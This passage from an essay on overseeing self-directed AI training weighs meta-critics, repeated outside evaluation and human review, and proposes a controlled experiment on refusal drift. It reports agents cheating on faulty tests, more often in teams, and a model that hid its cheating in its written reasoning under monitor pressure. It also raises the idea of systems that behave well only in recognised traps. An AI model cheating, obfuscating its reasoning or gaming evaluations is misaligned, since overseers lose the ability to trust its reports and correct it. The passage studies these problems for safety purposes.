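Schaul's meta-critic would drop practice games that do more harm than good. The Absolute Zero results are a hard test for this idea because each exercise looked harmless. A meta-critic that judged the exercises by their content would have kept them all, and one that measured refusals would have had trouble finding the cause. If a safety score falls by 5 points over 200 steps, the average drop per step is 0.025 points, about a hundredth of the standard error of a test with 400 requests. A meta-critic could still compare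 whole categories of exercise over long stretches of training, but only if someone had set it to track refusals.

Schaul also suggests showing designers a plain description of each game and the agent's learning curve on it, so that they can adjust how often the agent plays that game. Designers could then easily spot a narrowing range of tasks. Other kinds of drift would be harder to spot, because an agent can learn a harmless-sounding game well and still pick up a bad habit from it.

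Repeated external evaluation has the best record so far. Schaul expects that anyone who builds a superhuman system will want to check it continually and intervene during training rather than trust it to stay aligned. Shao and colleagues tested small models every ten steps, which shows that frequent checks are practical at that scale.

Chen and colleagues describe a more ambitious case, in which an automated system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. New versions kept setting records on the system's own development score without improving on an outside target. The system detected this and began treating a high development score as evidence against a version. It finished 8th of roughly 4,000 entrants on a public leaderboard. The episode shows that a system can correct a faulty proxy. It also supports Schaul's argument,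 because the outside target exposed a fault that the development score alone would not have revealed.

The tests have to resemble real use. An evaluator who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have found that 7% cheated, and might have approved them for work in teams, where nearly all of them cheated. The test results also must not be used to set the reward in training. In an experiment that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues lowered a model's reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

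Evaluation helps only if designers can act on a bad result. Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute Zero models a short round of safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. They consider this insufficient because the model had started at 64.0%, although the 1.25-point difference is well within the test's error. Ecoffet and colleagues point to a hopeful precedent in animal breeding. Foxes evolved without any human purpose, yet breeders tamed them in about 30 generations. Designers could also restore an earlier saved version of a model, though this would discard whatever it had learned since.

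Hughes and colleagues want people to remain the observers whose judgement matters. They say a system should explain its discoveries and point out the unexpected ones, so that people can give informed guidance. They suggest automated tools for interpreting neural networks, or systems designed to teach, and acknowledge that either would be difficult.

Having people review every proposal would also take a lot of time. The main Absolute Zero run involved about 96,000 proposals, so a person who spent one minute on each would need 1,600 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of this work, and studying which kinds of human input have the most effect. But a model of human preferences is another proxy, and people would have to check it as the system moved into areas they had never judged.

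### When people cannot follow the learning

Most of these safeguards weaken when people cannot understand what a system is learning:

| Safeguard | What people have to judge | If they cannot follow the learning |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Whether a result was good for them | It still covers effects they notice, but not hidden or delayed ones |
| Meta-critic | Whether a game does more good than harm | It depends on a proxy that nobody can correct |
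| Outside evaluation | Whether the system behaved acceptably in a test | It still works where the right behaviour is known in advance |
| People as the observer | What the system's new products mean | It fails, unless they stop the training at that point |

Outside evaluation works best because people can often judge a system's conduct without understanding its work. They do not need to follow a proof to see that a system used a computer without permission or kept running after they told it to stop. Vaid's faulty tests are particularly useful because no correct program can pass them, so a pass is strong evidence of cheating even if the program is too advanced for anyone to read. People could use similar tests on systems far more capable than themselves.

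A capable system might learn to recognise such traps and behave well only in them. Traps also can't show whether its work is worthwhile. If it filled a library with correct theorems that nobody understood, it could behave honestly in every test and we still wouldn't know whether it was pursuing the mathematics its designers cared about. In such areas, pausing until people have caught up is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't rely on a proxy, but it gives up some of the speed that made self-directed learning attractive.

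### The missing experiment

Shao and colleagues' results need a comparison with models that practised on tasks they had not chosen. Researchers could start with copies of one assistant that had ordinary safety training, and divide them into three groups:

- Self-set: each model writes its own exercises, and training rewards it for writing useful ones.
- Borrowed: each model practises, in the same order, on the exercises that one of the self-set models wrote.
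- Human-set: each model practises on exercises written by people, with the same subjects, number and success rates.

If refusals fell equally in all three groups, the likely cause would be programming practice in general. If they fell in the self-set and borrowed groups but not in the human-set group, the likely cause would be something in the model-written exercises. If they fell only in the self-set group, the likely cause would be the choosing itself or the training that rewards it.

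The researchers would have to track all three kinds of drift. They could run the models' programs on independent tests, count the kinds of exercise the models practised, and measure both refusals and cheating on faulty tests. Each group would need several runs, since a single run can't separate the effect of the tasks from chance. The researchers could also copy a system partway through training and continue training the copies with different random numbers, as Ecoffet and colleagues suggest. If the copies ended up behaving very differently, a good result from one run would offer little reassurance about the next.

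With models of 7 billion parameters, this would cost little by the standards of AI companies. It would not show what happens when a system learns things that people cannot follow, but researchers could imitate that situation. People who cannot program could supervise the self-set models and intervene whenever they thought something had gone wrong, while expert programmers separately recorded every change the supervisors missed.
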